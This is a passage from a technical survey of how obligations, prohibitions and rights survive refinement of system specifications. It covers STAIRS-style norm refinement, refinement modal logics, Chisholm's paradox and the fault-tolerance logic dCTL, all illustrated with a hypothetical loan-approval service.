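- *u*₁ ⊆ *u*₂, so everything forbidden stays forbidden;
- every set in *C*₁ contains some set in *C*₂, so no right disappears;
- every set in *C*₂ lies within some set in *C*₁, so no new right appears.

Solhaug and Stølen's earlier relation compared rules one at a time. A developer could broaden a trigger, narrow the body of an obligation or a right, widen the body of a prohibition, or add rules of any kind, including new rights. The later relation doesn't allow new rights, but it compares the combined effect of all the rules. A single obligation to log an incident and alert the user is therefore equivalent to two separate obligations, one for each action.

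A refinement can narrow the body of a right. For example, if refused applicants have a right to ask for a review "by phone or by letter", a refinement can change this to "by letter", because the body lists different ways of honouring the right and the service needs to offer only one of them. A lender who wants applicants to have both options has to write two rights. Dropping either one would then not be a refinement.

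Two results follow from these definitions. First, a system that adheres to the detailed rules also adheres to the abstract ones. Any *h* in *a*₂ is also in the larger set *a*₁, and any *h* outside *u*₂ is also outside the smaller set *u*₁. An alternative whose traces all lie in a set from *C*₂ also has them all in a larger set from *C*₁. A bank can therefore set general rules and let each department refine them, because any service that adheres to a department's version also adheres to the bank's.

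But a system that adheres to the abstract rules may violate the detailed ones. Suppose the lender changes the body of the prohibition from "approve at high risk" to "approve at high or medium risk" and keeps the other rules the same. The new norm set *P*₂ refines *P*₁, because the only change is that *u* has grown. *S*₁ adheres to *P*₁ but not to *P*₂, since two of its traces contain an approval at medium risk.

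### Excluding the traces that are no longer admissible

Solhaug and Stølen restore adherence by removing behaviour from the system. They define a set Δ of traces that were admissible under *P*₁ and are not under *P*₂. A trace *h* belongs to Δ if *S*₁ allows it and at least one of these is true:

- *h* is in *a*₁ but not in *a*₂;
- *h* is in *u*₂ but not in *u*₁;
- *h* is in some *H*₁ from *C*₁ but not in some smaller set *H*₂ ⊆ *H*₁ from *C*₂.

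The developer then adds Δ to the invalid traces of every alternative:

*S*₂ = {(*p*, *n* ∪ Δ) | (*p*, *n*) ∈ *S*₁}.

Solhaug and Stølen prove that *S*₂ refines *S*₁, and that *S*₂ adheres to *P*₂ if *S*₁ adheres to *P*₁. In the loan service, only the second condition matters, and Δ contains exactly the two traces with an approval at medium risk.

| Alternative | Allowed in *S*₁ | Allowed in *S*₂ |
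|---|---|---|
| Loan | approval at low or medium risk | approval at low risk |
| Refusal | refusal | refusal |
| Refusal after review | second refusal | second refusal |
| Loan after review | approval at medium risk | nothing |

In the first row, the construction does what the lender wants. The specification left the credit rule open, and the tighter prohibition settles part of it.

Some sets of traces have no sequence diagram, so a developer cannot always write down Δ. Solhaug and Stølen therefore give simpler methods that use only the old and new versions of a rule, which must have the same trigger. For a prohibition, the developer excludes every trace in which the trigger is followed by something newly forbidden. In the loan service, this removes the same two traces. For an obligation or a right, the developer excludes every trace in which the trigger is followed by an option that the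 new body leaves out.

The recipe for obligations can exclude traces that meet the obligation. Suppose the lender now requires reasons with every refusal, by changing the obligation's body to "any approval, or refuse with reasons". In one trace, the service refuses without reasons, then refuses again with reasons after a review. This trace meets the new obligation because a refusal with reasons follows *apply*, but the recipe excludes it because a refusal without reasons also follows *apply*.

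With rights, even Δ contains more traces than the rules require removing. If a right to ask "by phone or by letter" becomes a right to ask "by letter", Δ includes the traces in which an applicant asks by phone, although no rule forbids phone calls. A specification with one alternative for phone requests and another for letters already adheres to the new rule, yet the construction removes the phone requests.

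A new rule may also have a trigger that no earlier rule used. Suppose the lender adds an obligation to warn anyone who guarantees a loan. Under Solhaug and Stølen's approach, the developer can either prove that the service adheres to the new rule or exclude every trace that triggers it, since a service cannot violate a rule that never applies. Excluding the trigger is reasonable if the lender can manage without guarantors, but for a new rule with the trigger *refuse*, it would mean removing every refusal.

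### When an alternative has no behaviour left

In *S*₂, the alternative "Loan after review" allows no traces, so applicants can no longer get a loan after a review. The right to a second chance depended on this alternative, but *S*₂ still adheres to the right by the definition. Condition 3 requires an alternative whose allowed traces all contain *ask for review* followed by an approval, and an alternative with no traces meets this requirement because it has no trace that could violate it.

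The definition of adherence does not require an alternative to keep any traces. In their proof, Solhaug and Stølen dismiss the case of an empty alternative as trivial, and when they choose an alternative to satisfy a right, they do not check whether it still has any traces.

A harsher rule makes the problem easier to see. If the lender forbids all approvals but keeps the right to a second chance, the rules contradict each other whenever somebody asks for a review. The new norm set still refines *P*₁, so the theorem applies, and the construction empties both alternatives that contain loans to produce a specification that adheres to both rules. Solhaug calls a norm set inconsistent if no system adheres to it. Applied to specifications, this natural test for contradictions never finds any, because a specification whose alternatives are all empty adheres to every norm set. Even without empty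 alternatives, a service in which nobody can ask for a review would comply with both rules, so a useful test has to consider only systems that trigger the rules.

The result for a fixed norm set has the same gap. In STAIRS, a developer can refine a specification by declaring any traces invalid in every alternative. Doing this to every trace with *ask for review* empties two alternatives of *S*₁. The resulting specification refines *S*₁ and formally adheres to all four original rules, although nobody can ask for a review.

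Solhaug and Stølen warn that tightening the rules may remove traces that are critical for the system's functionality, and that developers may then have to backtrack and redesign. They do not mention that a right can hold vacuously as a result. Their earlier definition for finished systems would catch this, because it requires an actual trace that fulfils the right. Suppose the developer builds a service with exactly the traces that remain in *S*₂. When an applicant asks for a review, no continuation leads to a loan, so the finished service violates a rule that its specification adheres to.

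To close the gap, condition 3 must also require that the alternative allow at least one trace, and refinement must leave at least one trace in every alternative that had one. With both changes, adherence to a fixed norm set still carries over by the argument given above, and each triggered right is now honoured by an alternative that allows some behaviour. However, the construction can now fail. After excluding Δ, the developer has to check that each right that can still be triggered has a non-empty alternative to honour it. The simpler recipes need the same check, because removing traces can introduce a violation under the stricter definition. Solhaug and Stølen allow these recipes to exclude too much on the grounds that removing traces never does so.

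In the loan service, this check fails for the right to a second chance. The lender could allow reviews to lower a rating to low risk, but *S*₁ has no trace in which a rating falls to low risk after a review, and refinement cannot add one. The developer has to change *S*₁ itself. If "Loan after review" had allowed approval at either low or medium risk from the start, excluding the medium-risk trace would have left the low-risk one and preserved the right. Rights are therefore easier to protect when the first specification gives each one several possible traces.

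### Changes that are not refinements

Repealing a rule is not a refinement. If the lender drops the ban on high-risk loans, *u* shrinks for every trace with an application. The existing service still complies, because adhering to a norm set means adhering to each of its rules, and the remaining rules have not changed. But adhering to the new norm set does not guarantee adhering to the old one, since a new service could follow all the remaining rules and still grant high-risk loans.

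A new exception has the same effect on a smaller scale. Suppose the lender still forbids high-risk loans "unless someone guarantees them". The exception removes some traces from *u*, so the new rules do not refine the old ones. An exception to an obligation, such as allowing the service to leave an application undecided while the police investigate it, makes *a* larger. An exception to a right, such as denying a review to suspected fraudsters, removes a set from *C* for some traces. In each case the existing service remains compliant but cannot use the exception. For the service to grant guaranteed high-risk loans, the developer has to add traces to the system's specification, which is not a refinement of the system either.

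Granting a new right makes the rules more demanding, but the later relation does not count it as a refinement. If the lender gives every applicant a right to see the credit report, the service may have no alternative in which an applicant sees it, and excluding traces cannot create one. The same problem arises if the lender extends the right to a review to people who received a smaller loan than they wanted. The earlier relation counts both changes as refinements, but the developer must then prove that the service offers the new option.

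Many reforms tighten one rule and loosen another. A lender might ban medium-risk loans and also start allowing high-risk loans with a guarantor. The new norm set as a whole then does not refine the old one, but the developer can deal with the rules separately. Results about unchanged rules still hold as long as the developer only refines the system. For the tightened rule, the developer can apply the construction and check for empty alternatives. If the developer adds traces to use the loosened rule, they need to check those traces against every rule.

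Finally, these definitions compare sets of traces made up of the same messages, but detailed rules often use new ones. In one of Solhaug and Stølen's examples, an application has to alert the user after a failed login. They later split the application into a security administrator and a log, and the administrator has to record the failure before alerting the user. They count this as a refinement because the messages between the user and the application stay the same, but this kind of refinement needs a separate definition for splitting one part of a system into several. A principle such as "treat applicants fairly" contains no messages to compare, so someone has to translate it into rules before any of these relations apply.

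## Logics that reason about all possible refinements

The last section showed that tightening one rule can remove a right from the specification, and that the developer would discover this only by checking the new version. Some logics have operators for reasoning in advance about which norms will hold however development continues, and which ones the developer can still bring about. □Φ means that Φ is true in every refinement of the present system, and ◇Φ means that Φ is true in at least one. The symbols no longer stand for must- and may-transitions. If Φ is a norm, □Φ means that the norm is settled, and ◇Φ means that it is achievable.

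The two main logics of this kind were built for purposes other than reasoning about norms. Piribauer and Zschuppe studied how properties change when a model checker works with increasingly detailed models of a system, and refinement modal logic began as a logic of how agents gain knowledge. Their application to obligations, prohibitions and rights is inferred from their theorems, as are the loan examples.

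### Refinement by splitting states

An abstraction, in Piribauer and Zschuppe's sense, groups the states of a system together. A function *f* maps each state of the detailed system to a state of the abstract one, every abstract state represents at least one detailed state, and three conditions hold:

1. *f* preserves labels.
2. The abstract system has a step from *s* to *s′* exactly when the detailed system has a step from some state that *f* maps to *s* to some state that *f* maps to *s′*.
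3. The abstract initial states are exactly those to which *f* maps the detailed initial states.

Every state must also have at least one successor. Refining an abstraction therefore means splitting its states and dividing their steps among the parts.

Splitting an abstract state can make a true formula false. Piribauer and Zschuppe's example is a system that raises or lowers a number *x* by 1 at each step. The formula ∃X ∃X ∃X (*x* = 0) means that three steps can lead to a state where *x* is 0. It is true of a coarse abstraction of this system and false of a finer one. This can happen, for example, if *x* starts at 0 and the coarse abstraction merges all other numbers into one state. The abstraction then has a path that leaves 0, stays in the merged state for a step, and returns to 0, although three steps of the original system always lead to an odd number. Separating the odd numbers from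 the even ones removes this path.

Formulas in ACTL, the universal fragment of CTL, stay true under refinement. They use the path quantifier ∀ but not ∃, and they apply negation only to basic facts. The function *f* is a forward simulation, so every path of the refinement matches a path of the abstraction, and what holds on all abstract paths also holds on all paths of the refinement. A formula with ∃ may become false, because it may depend on an abstract path that no path of the refinement matches.

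The three loan norms fare differently under this kind of refinement. Assume that every version of the service has a single initial state. For the six-state service from the first section, the results are:

| Norm | True now | True in some refinement (◇) | True in every refinement (□) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition: ∀G (HighRisk → ∀X ¬Approved) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Obligation: ∀F (Approved ∨ Refused) | No | Yes | No |
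| Right: ∀G (Refused → ∃X Review) | Yes | Yes | No |

The prohibition and the obligation are both in ACTL, so once either is true, no later refinement can make it false. The prohibition is already true. The obligation is false because an application can wait forever. A developer can make it true by splitting Received into two states, where the first leads only to the second and the second leads only to an assessment. Each application then waits for exactly one step.

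The right is true but not settled, because the developer can split Refused as in the first section and leave some refused applicants without a step to Review. The right is settled only if every refused applicant must go straight to a review, or if the service never refuses anyone. If a refused applicant can do anything else next, the developer can add a copy of that state that keeps only the other step. Under this kind of refinement, a right is therefore settled only if the step it permits is also required.

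The three-valued answers for marked specifications made a similar distinction, but they relied on marks that protect particular steps, and the specification here has no such marks.

### General laws of refinement

Some statements about □ and ◇ are true whatever norm they concern. Four of them matter here, where *p* stands for any property that CTL can express:

| Axiom | As a statement about development |
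|---|---|
| (T) *p* → ◇*p* | A norm that holds now is achievable, because leaving the system unchanged counts as a refinement. |
| (4) ◇◇*p* → ◇*p* | Whatever two successive refinements can achieve, a single refinement can achieve. |
| (.2) ◇□*p* → □◇*p* | If one line of development can settle a norm, no other line can put it out of reach. |
| (.1) □◇*p* → ◇□*p* | If a norm stays achievable whatever the developer does, some refinement settles it. |

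The logic S4 consists of the first two axioms and the basic rules of modal logic. S4.2 adds the confluence axiom (.2), S4.1 adds (.1), and S4.2.1 adds both. Which of them applies depends on the refinements under consideration:

| Refinements considered | Laws that always hold | Limit on further laws |
|---|---|---|
| Finite abstractions of one fixed system | S4.2 | For some systems, exactly S4.2 |
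| All abstractions of one fixed system | S4.2.1 | For some systems, exactly S4.2.1 |
| All transition systems | S4.1 | No law outside S4.2.1 or outside S4FPF, a logic of yes-or-no decisions |

The first two rows suit an auditor who studies a finished service through increasingly detailed models. The last row suits a developer who has not yet decided what the finished service will be. Piribauer and Zschuppe leave open exactly which laws hold in the developer's case.

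(.2) holds for a fixed system because any two of its abstractions have a common refinement. Suppose one auditor groups the service's states by the applicant's income and another groups them by employment status. Grouping them by both refines both models, and the result is finite if the two models are. Auditors can therefore divide their work. If one finds a model in which the prohibition is settled and another finds a model in which the obligation is settled, both norms hold in the service itself.

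(.1) holds when every abstraction of the service counts as a model, because the service is then its own most detailed model. No further refinement can change whether a norm is true in the service, so to prove that it holds there, it is enough to show that every model of the service has a refinement in which the norm is true.

A fixed service also makes it easier to determine whether the right holds. If every refused state in the finished service has a step to Review, then every abstract state that represents refused states has one too, so the right is true in all the models without becoming a duty. But an auditor cannot infer from a coarse model that the right holds in the finished service, because an abstract Refused state has a step to Review even if only one of the states it represents has one.

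Piribauer and Zschuppe describe their results as negative to some degree. For some systems, CTL properties obey no general laws beyond those implied by the shape of the refinement relation, so a verification tool has little to exploit. They note that a particular system and abstraction may obey more laws, and leave finding the conditions for this to future work. Deciding whether a modal formula is a law of S4.2 or S4.2.1 is PSPACE-complete, but this result doesn't measure how hard it is to find out whether a given norm is settled in a given service.

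### Buttons, switches and decisions

Piribauer and Zschuppe use control statements to show that no further laws hold. A control statement is a formula whose truth value changes in a known pattern as refinement proceeds. Joel Hamkins and Benedikt Löwe introduced the technique to study models of set theory.

A pure button is a formula that a refinement can always make true and that then stays true under further refinement. The obligation to decide is a pure button for an auditor if the finished service decides every application. Coarse models may contain a waiting loop that makes the obligation false, but it becomes true once the model is detailed enough. Because a pure button stays true, one model in which it is true is enough to show that it is true in the service.

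For the developer, the same obligation is only a weak button, meaning it may become impossible to make true. The service that leaves every application in Received counts as a refinement here, as long as it also contains a copy of the original service that no application can reach. Condition 2 requires each abstract step to have a detailed counterpart, but the counterpart need not be reachable. Once the developer chooses this service, no further refinement can make it decide anything.

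A switch is a formula that refinement can always make true and can always make false again. A loan norm can be a switch only if the service has infinitely many states. Suppose a lender offers infinitely many loan products, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. For product *n*, an application goes through *n* rounds of checks and a review goes through another *n* rounds. The norm is that if the applications for a product are certain to end, its reviews are certain to end too.

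The service satisfies this norm, since all its checks end. But a model with finitely many states must merge rounds of checks for all but a few products, which creates loops where the checks could go on forever. If an auditor separates all the rounds for applications for product 50 but leaves the rounds for its reviews merged, the norm is false in the model. Separating the review rounds as well makes it true again, until the auditor starts on the applications for product 51. The norm is always achievable, but no finite model fixes its truth value for all further refinements, so (.1) is not a general law for finite abstractions. This problem does not arise if the service has finitely many states, because the service is then one of its own finite abstractions.

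If infinite models are also allowed, an auditor can reach the service itself through refinement, and after that no switch can be flipped. Piribauer and Zschuppe therefore define restricted switches, which work only until a certain button becomes true.

A decision is a pair of weak buttons that exclude each other. As long as neither is true, a refinement can make either of them true, but doing so puts the other out of reach. The loan service has such a pair:

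- ∀F Review: every application gets a human review.
- ∀G ¬Review: no application ever gets one.

A regulator who wants a person to look at every case might impose the first formula as a norm. It is false of the six-state service, where some applicants get a loan straight away. The developer can still make it true by refining the service so that it refuses everyone at first and then reviews every refusal. The developer can instead remove every reachable step to Review, while leaving an unreachable copy of the old service in place. Both formulas are in ACTL, so later refinements cannot undo either choice. After the second choice, the regulator's norm is false in every later version.

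Axiom (.2) therefore fails for the developer. Let *p* be the regulator's norm. The formula ◇□*p* is true of the six-state service because one line of development leads to a service whose refinements all satisfy the norm. But □◇*p* is false because the other line leads to a service with no refinement that satisfies it. These two services have no common refinement, because every application in such a refinement would have to both reach a review and never reach one.

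An auditor cannot face this conflict. In the finished service, all, only some, or none of the applications reach a review. Two models of that service cannot imply opposite answers, because both would have to be true of it.

Piribauer and Zschuppe give the example of an endless series of forks. At fork *i*, the system passes through either state *aᵢ* or state *bᵢ*, and a refinement can make one of the two unreachable, but not both. The logic S4FPF captures this pattern. It contains the laws that hold for any finite number of independent yes-or-no decisions, each open until it is made and final afterward.

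(.1) does hold for the developer, because any service has a refinement in which only one path is reachable from the initial state. For instance, the service might rate every application low and approve it. Such a service leaves no choices, so every norm that CTL can express is settled in it, one way or the other. The axiom guarantees that a norm which always remains achievable can be settled, but the service that settles it may be useless.

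### Refinement modal logic

The other logic allows a developer to delete steps. In *Refinement Modal Logic*, Bozzelli, van Ditmarsch and colleagues (2018) define a refinement as the converse of a simulation, so every step of the refined system matches a step of the original, but the original may have steps that the refined system lacks. Equivalently, a developer duplicates states without changing the system's behaviour, then removes some steps. Van Ditmarsch (2020), in *To Be Announced*, surveys this logic alongside others that quantify over changes in information. When the logic is used to describe such changes, a step leads to a situation that an agent considers possible, and removing the step means that the agent has learned something.

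States in this logic do not need successors, so every system has a refinement with no steps. Any prohibition on what the system does next can therefore be achieved by making it do nothing, which is an even simpler version of the idle service.

It also explains why (.2) holds here without a fixed final system. Any two refinements of the same system have a common refinement, obtained by deleting every step from either one. But (.2) does not protect the applicant. If a refinement may delete any step, no option is ever settled, because the next refinement can remove it.

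Bozzelli and colleagues avoid this by giving each agent its own steps and refinement operators. Let *l* be the lender and *a* the applicant. The formula ∃ₗ φ means φ is true in some refinement that removes only the lender's steps, and ∀ₗ φ means φ is true in every such refinement. The applicant's steps must still have matches in both directions.

This distinction is useful for rights. Suppose *ask for review* is the applicant's step, and *wait*, *approve*, *refuse* and both ratings are the lender's. Each refused state in a refinement of the lender's steps must match a refused state in the original service. The original state offers a review, so the refined state must offer one too. The right is therefore settled with respect to any refinement of the lender's steps, and the applicant has no duty to use it. But the lender can still delete *rate low* after a review, so the review might never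 lead to a loan.

Must-transitions protect a step in a similar way, but Bozzelli and colleagues call their refinement and modal refinement incomparable. Every must-transition is also a may-transition, whereas two agents' steps are independent of each other.

Several standard questions in system design become short formulas in this logic. Bozzelli and colleagues consider devices with some actions that the designer controls and others that belong to the environment. In the loan service, their questions become:

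| Formula | Question |
|---|---|
| ∃ₗ φ | Can the lender restrict its own steps so that φ holds? |
| ∀ₐ φ | Does φ hold whichever of their options applicants leave unused? |
| ∃ₗ ∀ₐ φ | Can the lender restrict its own steps so that φ holds whichever options applicants leave unused? |

For the last two, they recommend also requiring that the environment never block the system on its own turn. Otherwise, φ could fail merely because the environment does nothing.

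Another of their examples moves a choice to an earlier point. They ask whether a protocol that controls access to a shared resource has a refinement in which a process about to gain access is already certain to do so one step before. A lender could ask the same about approvals. LowRisk has such a refinement, because the developer can split that state into one that leads only to Approved and another that leads only to Refused. The outcome is then fixed as soon as the assessment is complete, and the lender could tell the applicant at once.

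### Removing the refinement operators

Although these formulas describe infinitely many refinements, the refinement operators add no expressive power. Every formula of refinement modal logic is equivalent to a formula of basic modal logic, which has operators for the next step but not for "always" or "eventually". *Modal Logic for Simulation, Refinement, and Mutual Ignorance* (van Ditmarsch, French and colleagues, 2025) gives axioms for removing the refinement operators one at a time. It covers only refinements that may remove any agent's steps, so its axioms are simpler than earlier ones.

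For example, suppose we ask whether the loan service can be refined so that LowRisk has at least one next state and every next state is labeled Approved. One axiom reduces this to whether LowRisk now has a next state that can be refined to one where Approved is true. By another axiom, refinement never changes basic facts, so the question becomes whether ∃X Approved is true at LowRisk now. It is, so the axioms show that such a refinement exists without a search through refinements.

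Bozzelli and colleagues show that refinement operators make the logic exponentially more succinct, so any translation that removes them must make some formulas exponentially longer. Basic modal logic cannot express norms such as "every application gets a decision", which place no limit on the number of steps. To cover such norms, Bozzelli and colleagues also add refinement operators to the modal μ-calculus, which can express "always" and "eventually". Again the operators add no expressive power, but the complexity becomes non-elementary, meaning that the worst-case time needed to decide whether a formula is satisfiable grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials.

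Van Ditmarsch and colleagues also study an operator for the opposite direction, which expresses that a formula is true in some system that simulates the present one. In their setting, this returns agents to an earlier time when they knew less. For a specification, it means relaxing the system to allow more steps, as a developer must do to use a new exception to a rule. Relaxation preserves the formulas that refinement can make false. If a refused applicant can ask for a review now, ∃X Review stays true at that state however much the developer adds. But the general right to ask for a review can still fail, because the developer might add new refused states that offer no review.

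The axioms for simulation need more care than those for refinement, because a relaxed system can gain next states unrelated to the old ones. Unless φ is satisfiable, the system cannot gain a next state in which φ is true, and testing satisfiability for a formula of basic modal logic takes polynomial space. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues offer one set of axioms that includes this test. A second set avoids it by referring to a single system in which every combination of basic facts is one step away from every other. Every system is a refinement of this one, so a formula is satisfiable exactly when some refinement of this system makes it true. The system represents complete ignorance of the facts when modelling agents, and the specification that permits everything when developing software.

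## Norms for what to do after a violation

A norm can hold in every refinement of a specification and still fail in the running service, because disks break, employees make mistakes and developers overlook bugs. A lender therefore also needs norms for what to do after a failure. For example, the service must not disclose an applicant's data, but if it does, the lender must notify the applicant. The second norm is a contrary-to-duty norm, because it applies only after the service violates the first. Such norms lead to contradictions in standard deontic logic, and a refinement proof can succeed without checking them.

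### Chisholm's paradox

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm described the logical problem in 1963. Let *d* mean that the service discloses an applicant's data, and *n* that the lender sends the applicant a notice of disclosure. The lender also wants no false alarms, so it should not send a notice if there was no disclosure. One day the service leaks. Four statements describe the situation:

1. O ¬*d*: the service ought not to disclose the data.
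2. O (¬*d* → ¬*n*): it ought to be that if the service does not disclose the data, the lender sends no notice.
3. *d* → O *n*: if the service discloses the data, the lender ought to send a notice.
4. *d*: the service discloses the data.

Standard deontic logic derives a contradiction from them:

5. O (¬*d* → ¬*n*) → (O ¬*d* → O ¬*n*), by the axiom for implications.
6. O ¬*n*, from 1, 2 and 5.
7. O *n*, from 3 and 4.

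Lines 6 and 7 cannot both be true, because the logic does not allow O *n* and O ¬*n* together. Yet the four statements describe an ordinary violation at a lender.

Rewriting the conditionals doesn't help. If line 3 becomes O (*d* → *n*), it follows from line 1 alone, because ¬*d* → (*d* → *n*) is a tautology. O (*d* → ¬*n*) follows from line 1 in the same way, and neither formula yields a duty to notify after the leak. If line 2 becomes ¬*d* → O ¬*n*, it is true just because the service leaked, so it no longer expresses a separate norm.

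Taking time into account removes this contradiction. In models like Rong and Ding's, where ideal alternatives share the actual past, the duty not to disclose applies before the leak and the duty to notify applies afterward. But this does not help if both norms concern the same act. Suppose the lender adds, "if you disclose the data, disclose them in encrypted form". Disclosing encrypted data is a way of disclosing data, so a duty to disclose encrypted data implies a duty to disclose data, which contradicts the prohibition. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) examines a well-known example of the same kind, in which a cottage must not have a fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white.

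They warn against treating the second norm as an exception to the first. "You may disclose data if you encrypt them" would let the lender disclose encrypted data at any time. They instead use answer-set programming, in which a solver looks for sets of conclusions that a program's rules support. The solver may break their norms for a penalty, so it can derive the duty to encrypt once the service discloses data. However, their program excludes any answer that contains both an act and a prohibition on it, so after a disclosure the original prohibition is missing from the conclusions and appears only as a penalty.

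### A duty that nothing triggers

The refinement problem arises even if the logic is sound. The formula ∀G (Disclosed → ∀F Notified) can express the duty to notify, but it holds for the six-state loan service only because none of the service's states is labelled Disclosed.

If the specification has no variable for disclosure, a leak in the detailed service is a new event that leaves the six states unchanged. The refinement proof then succeeds, as it did for the service that sold applicants' data, and the lender learns nothing about notices. If the specification has such a variable and it is always false, the proof fails for any service whose model includes a leak. A successful proof then shows that the modelled service never leaks, so the lender has proved the duty to notify only for services that never need to notify anyone. If the real service leaks anyway, perhaps because an employee copies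 a file, it no longer matches the model, and the proof does not apply to it.

The specification needs a way to include the leak, and the notice that follows it, without permitting the leak. The refinement relations so far treat every step in the specification as allowed unless a separate norm forbids it. If we only added the leak and the notice as steps, a service that leaks every application and notifies every applicant would satisfy the specification.

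### Normal and faulty states

In their work on fault tolerance, Castro, Kilmurray and colleagues (*dCTL*, 2011) add a set of normal states to a transition system and count all other states as faulty. A step into a faulty state is a fault, and a normal run passes only through normal states. Every normal state must have at least one normal successor, so the service can always continue without a fault.

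Their logic, dCTL, extends computation tree logic with three operators. In the table, ψ is a formula about a run.

| Formula | True in a state if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| O ψ | ψ holds from every position of every normal run that starts there | O ¬Disclosed: no normal run includes a disclosure |
| P ψ | ψ holds from every position of some normal run that starts there | P ⊤: the state is normal |
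| R ψ | ψ holds from every faulty position of every run that starts there | R F Notified: a notice follows every fault |

R stands for "repair". Suppose a fault can take the service from its normal state, Working, to a faulty state, Disclosed. From there it always goes to Notified and then back to Working. In Working, O ¬Disclosed (the prohibition on disclosure), O ¬Notified (the ban on false alarms) and R F Notified (the duty to notify) are all true. They don't contradict each other, because O concerns normal runs and R concerns what follows a fault.

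O cannot express the duty to notify after the leak. No normal run starts in a faulty state, so O ψ is true in such a state for every ψ, even a contradiction. R avoids this by covering all runs, but R F Notified means that the service does notify applicants, not that it ought to. The lender has to write any norm for late notices explicitly. dCTL allows a conditional between two formulas about runs, so R (F Late ⇒ F Reported) could require a report to the regulator whenever a notice is late.

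Castro and colleagues use such conditionals to state how much damage a system can withstand. In one example, a memory cell stores three copies of a bit and returns the majority value. After a fault flips one copy, the cell still returns the last value written if no second fault occurs before the next read or write. In another, three computers pass a token around a ring, and the token can get lost. The guarantee that the next computer has the token at the next step then weakens to a guarantee that it eventually has the token, which also needs a fairness assumption.

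The operators translate into temporal logic with an extra label, *normal*: O ψ becomes ∀(G *normal* → G ψ), and R ψ becomes ∀G (¬*normal* → ψ). These formulas belong to CTL\*, for which model checking is PSPACE-complete, but Castro and colleagues prove that model checking dCTL takes only polynomial time in the sizes of the model and the formula.

The result depends on who decides which states count as faults. If the developer marks every leak as a fault, O ¬Disclosed stays true no matter how often the service leaks. A reviewer should therefore ask whether the developer could have prevented each fault.

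### Masking, non-masking and failsafe tolerance

*Characterizing Fault-Tolerant Systems by Means of Simulation Relations* (Demasi, Castro and colleagues, 2013) uses the same marks to compare a specification with an implementation that can suffer faults. The developer chooses which labels to compare. The paper defines three relations. In all three, each initial state needs a related initial state in the other system, related states must agree on the chosen labels, and the normal steps of each system must match normal steps of the other. The relations differ in what they require after a fault.

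| Relation | Requirement after a fault in the implementation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | The new state is related to the current abstract state or to one of its normal successors | A backup server takes over, and applicants notice nothing |
| Non-masking | As for masking, or some path leads back to a related state | The website shows a wrong status until the service restores its database |
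| Failsafe | The new state has the same chosen labels as the current abstract state or one of its normal successors | The credit model crashes, and the service stops granting loans |

The memory cell illustrates the first two. If at most one copy can flip before the next operation, the cell masks the fault. If two can flip, the majority may be wrong for a while, so the cell is only non-masking.

The theorems concern dCTL⁻, a version of the logic without R and without conditionals between formulas about runs. For a formula φ, let φᴺ be the same formula with O in place of ∀ and P in place of ∃. Suppose φ uses only the chosen labels and φᴺ is true in an abstract state. Demasi and colleagues state the following results for a related concrete state:

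- Under masking, φ is true on fair runs.
- Under non-masking, ∀F ∀G φ is true on fair runs, so φ eventually becomes true for good.
- Under failsafe, φ is true if it is a safety property.

A run is fair, for example, if it eventually takes a normal step whenever normal steps keep becoming available. The condition on φᴺ can be stricter than it looks, because O requires its content to hold from every position of a run, not just from the first.

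The definition of φᴺ covers "until" and the operators derived from it, but not "next". This matters because masking lets a fault leave the abstract state unchanged. For example, if the specification assesses every application in one step, a server restart can delay the assessment by a step and still count as masked.

Masking preserves the applicant's right to ask for a review, which ordinary refinement may remove. Every state the implementation can reach, faulty or not, is related to some abstract state. If the implementation state is labelled Refused, so is the abstract state, which has a normal step to Review. The implementation state must have a matching step, so the applicant can ask for a review even during a fault.

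The other two theorems need stronger assumptions than the paper gives. Suppose a service can leak again after every recovery. It is non-masking, but from every state it reaches, some run includes a disclosure, so ∀F ∀G ¬Disclosed is false. A weaker result does hold. If the faults stop and the service recovers, the rest of that run contains no disclosure.

The failsafe definition, as printed, checks the labels only in the first state after a fault. Suppose a crash leaves the data private, and the service then publishes them as it restarts. The first faulty state has the right labels, so the service counts as failsafe even though it later violates the prohibition. To exclude this case, the definition would also have to require each later step to match a step in the specification or leave the abstract state unchanged.

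The relations otherwise suit stepwise development because they are transitive and algorithms can check them in polynomial time. Any masking relation is also non-masking and failsafe. Demasi (2014), in *Synthesizing Fault-Tolerant Programs from Deontic Logic Specifications*, automatically generates programs from a dCTL⁻ specification and a required degree of fault tolerance.

However, none of the three relations checks the duty to notify. If the lender includes Disclosed among the chosen labels, no service can mask a leak, because no state in the specification has that label. If the lender leaves it out, a leak can count as masked, but the theorems do not cover formulas about disclosure. Non-masking requires only some path back to normal, so a service that leaks, tells nobody and carries on would pass. dCTL⁻ also has no R with which to state the duty.

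If the model of the final service is small enough, the lender can check R F Notified on it directly. Otherwise, the lender can put the leak and the notice into the specification, treat *normal* as an ordinary label, and use a forward simulation. Every run of the detailed service then has a matching abstract run with the same labels and the same faults, so if a notice follows every fault in the specification, one also follows every fault in the detailed service. The simulation also prevents a developer from labelling a leak as normal, because the specification contains no normal state labelled Disclosed.

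### Deadlines and conflicting duties

dCTL does not record which duties are in force after a leak, or how many the lender has violated. Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic*, address both with deontic temporal equilibrium logic, which adds time and norms to the logic behind answer-set programming.

One approach weakens the axiom that caused the contradiction in Chisholm's paradox. An act can then be both obligatory and forbidden at the same moment, provided the model determines whether the act happens. One of the two norms is violated either way. For example, if the service discloses data, it must disclose them in encrypted form, so disclosure is both obligatory and forbidden that day, but the model remains consistent. If the model doesn't determine whether the disclosure happens, the conflict is still a contradiction.

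"Repeaters" can express deadlines by renewing a norm at every step until a stopping condition holds or another rule cancels it. If a lender must notify the applicant within three days of a leak, the repeater produces the obligation only when the lender sends the notice or the deadline arrives, so a missed deadline counts as one violation, not three. If the lender must also keep the leaked file offline until an audit ends, the repeater produces that obligation every day, and each day of failure counts separately.

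Their main example combines the two kinds of duty. People who test positive for a disease must stay in quarantine until they test negative. Anyone in quarantine when they test positive must also report being in quarantine before they test negative. Anyone who breaks quarantine must not report being in it. Someone who postpones the report and then leaves quarantine can end up on the last day with both a duty to report and a duty not to. The logic represents this dilemma, but the person violates a norm either way.

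In this logic, an "or" inside an obligation cannot express a duty that leaves the choice to the loan service, because an obligation to "approve or refuse" is equivalent to an obligation to approve or an obligation to refuse. The lender would need to make a separate statement, such as "the service decides", obligatory. The inference from "post the letter" to "post it or burn it" still holds, but it is harmless, because its conclusion means only that posting is obligatory or burning is.

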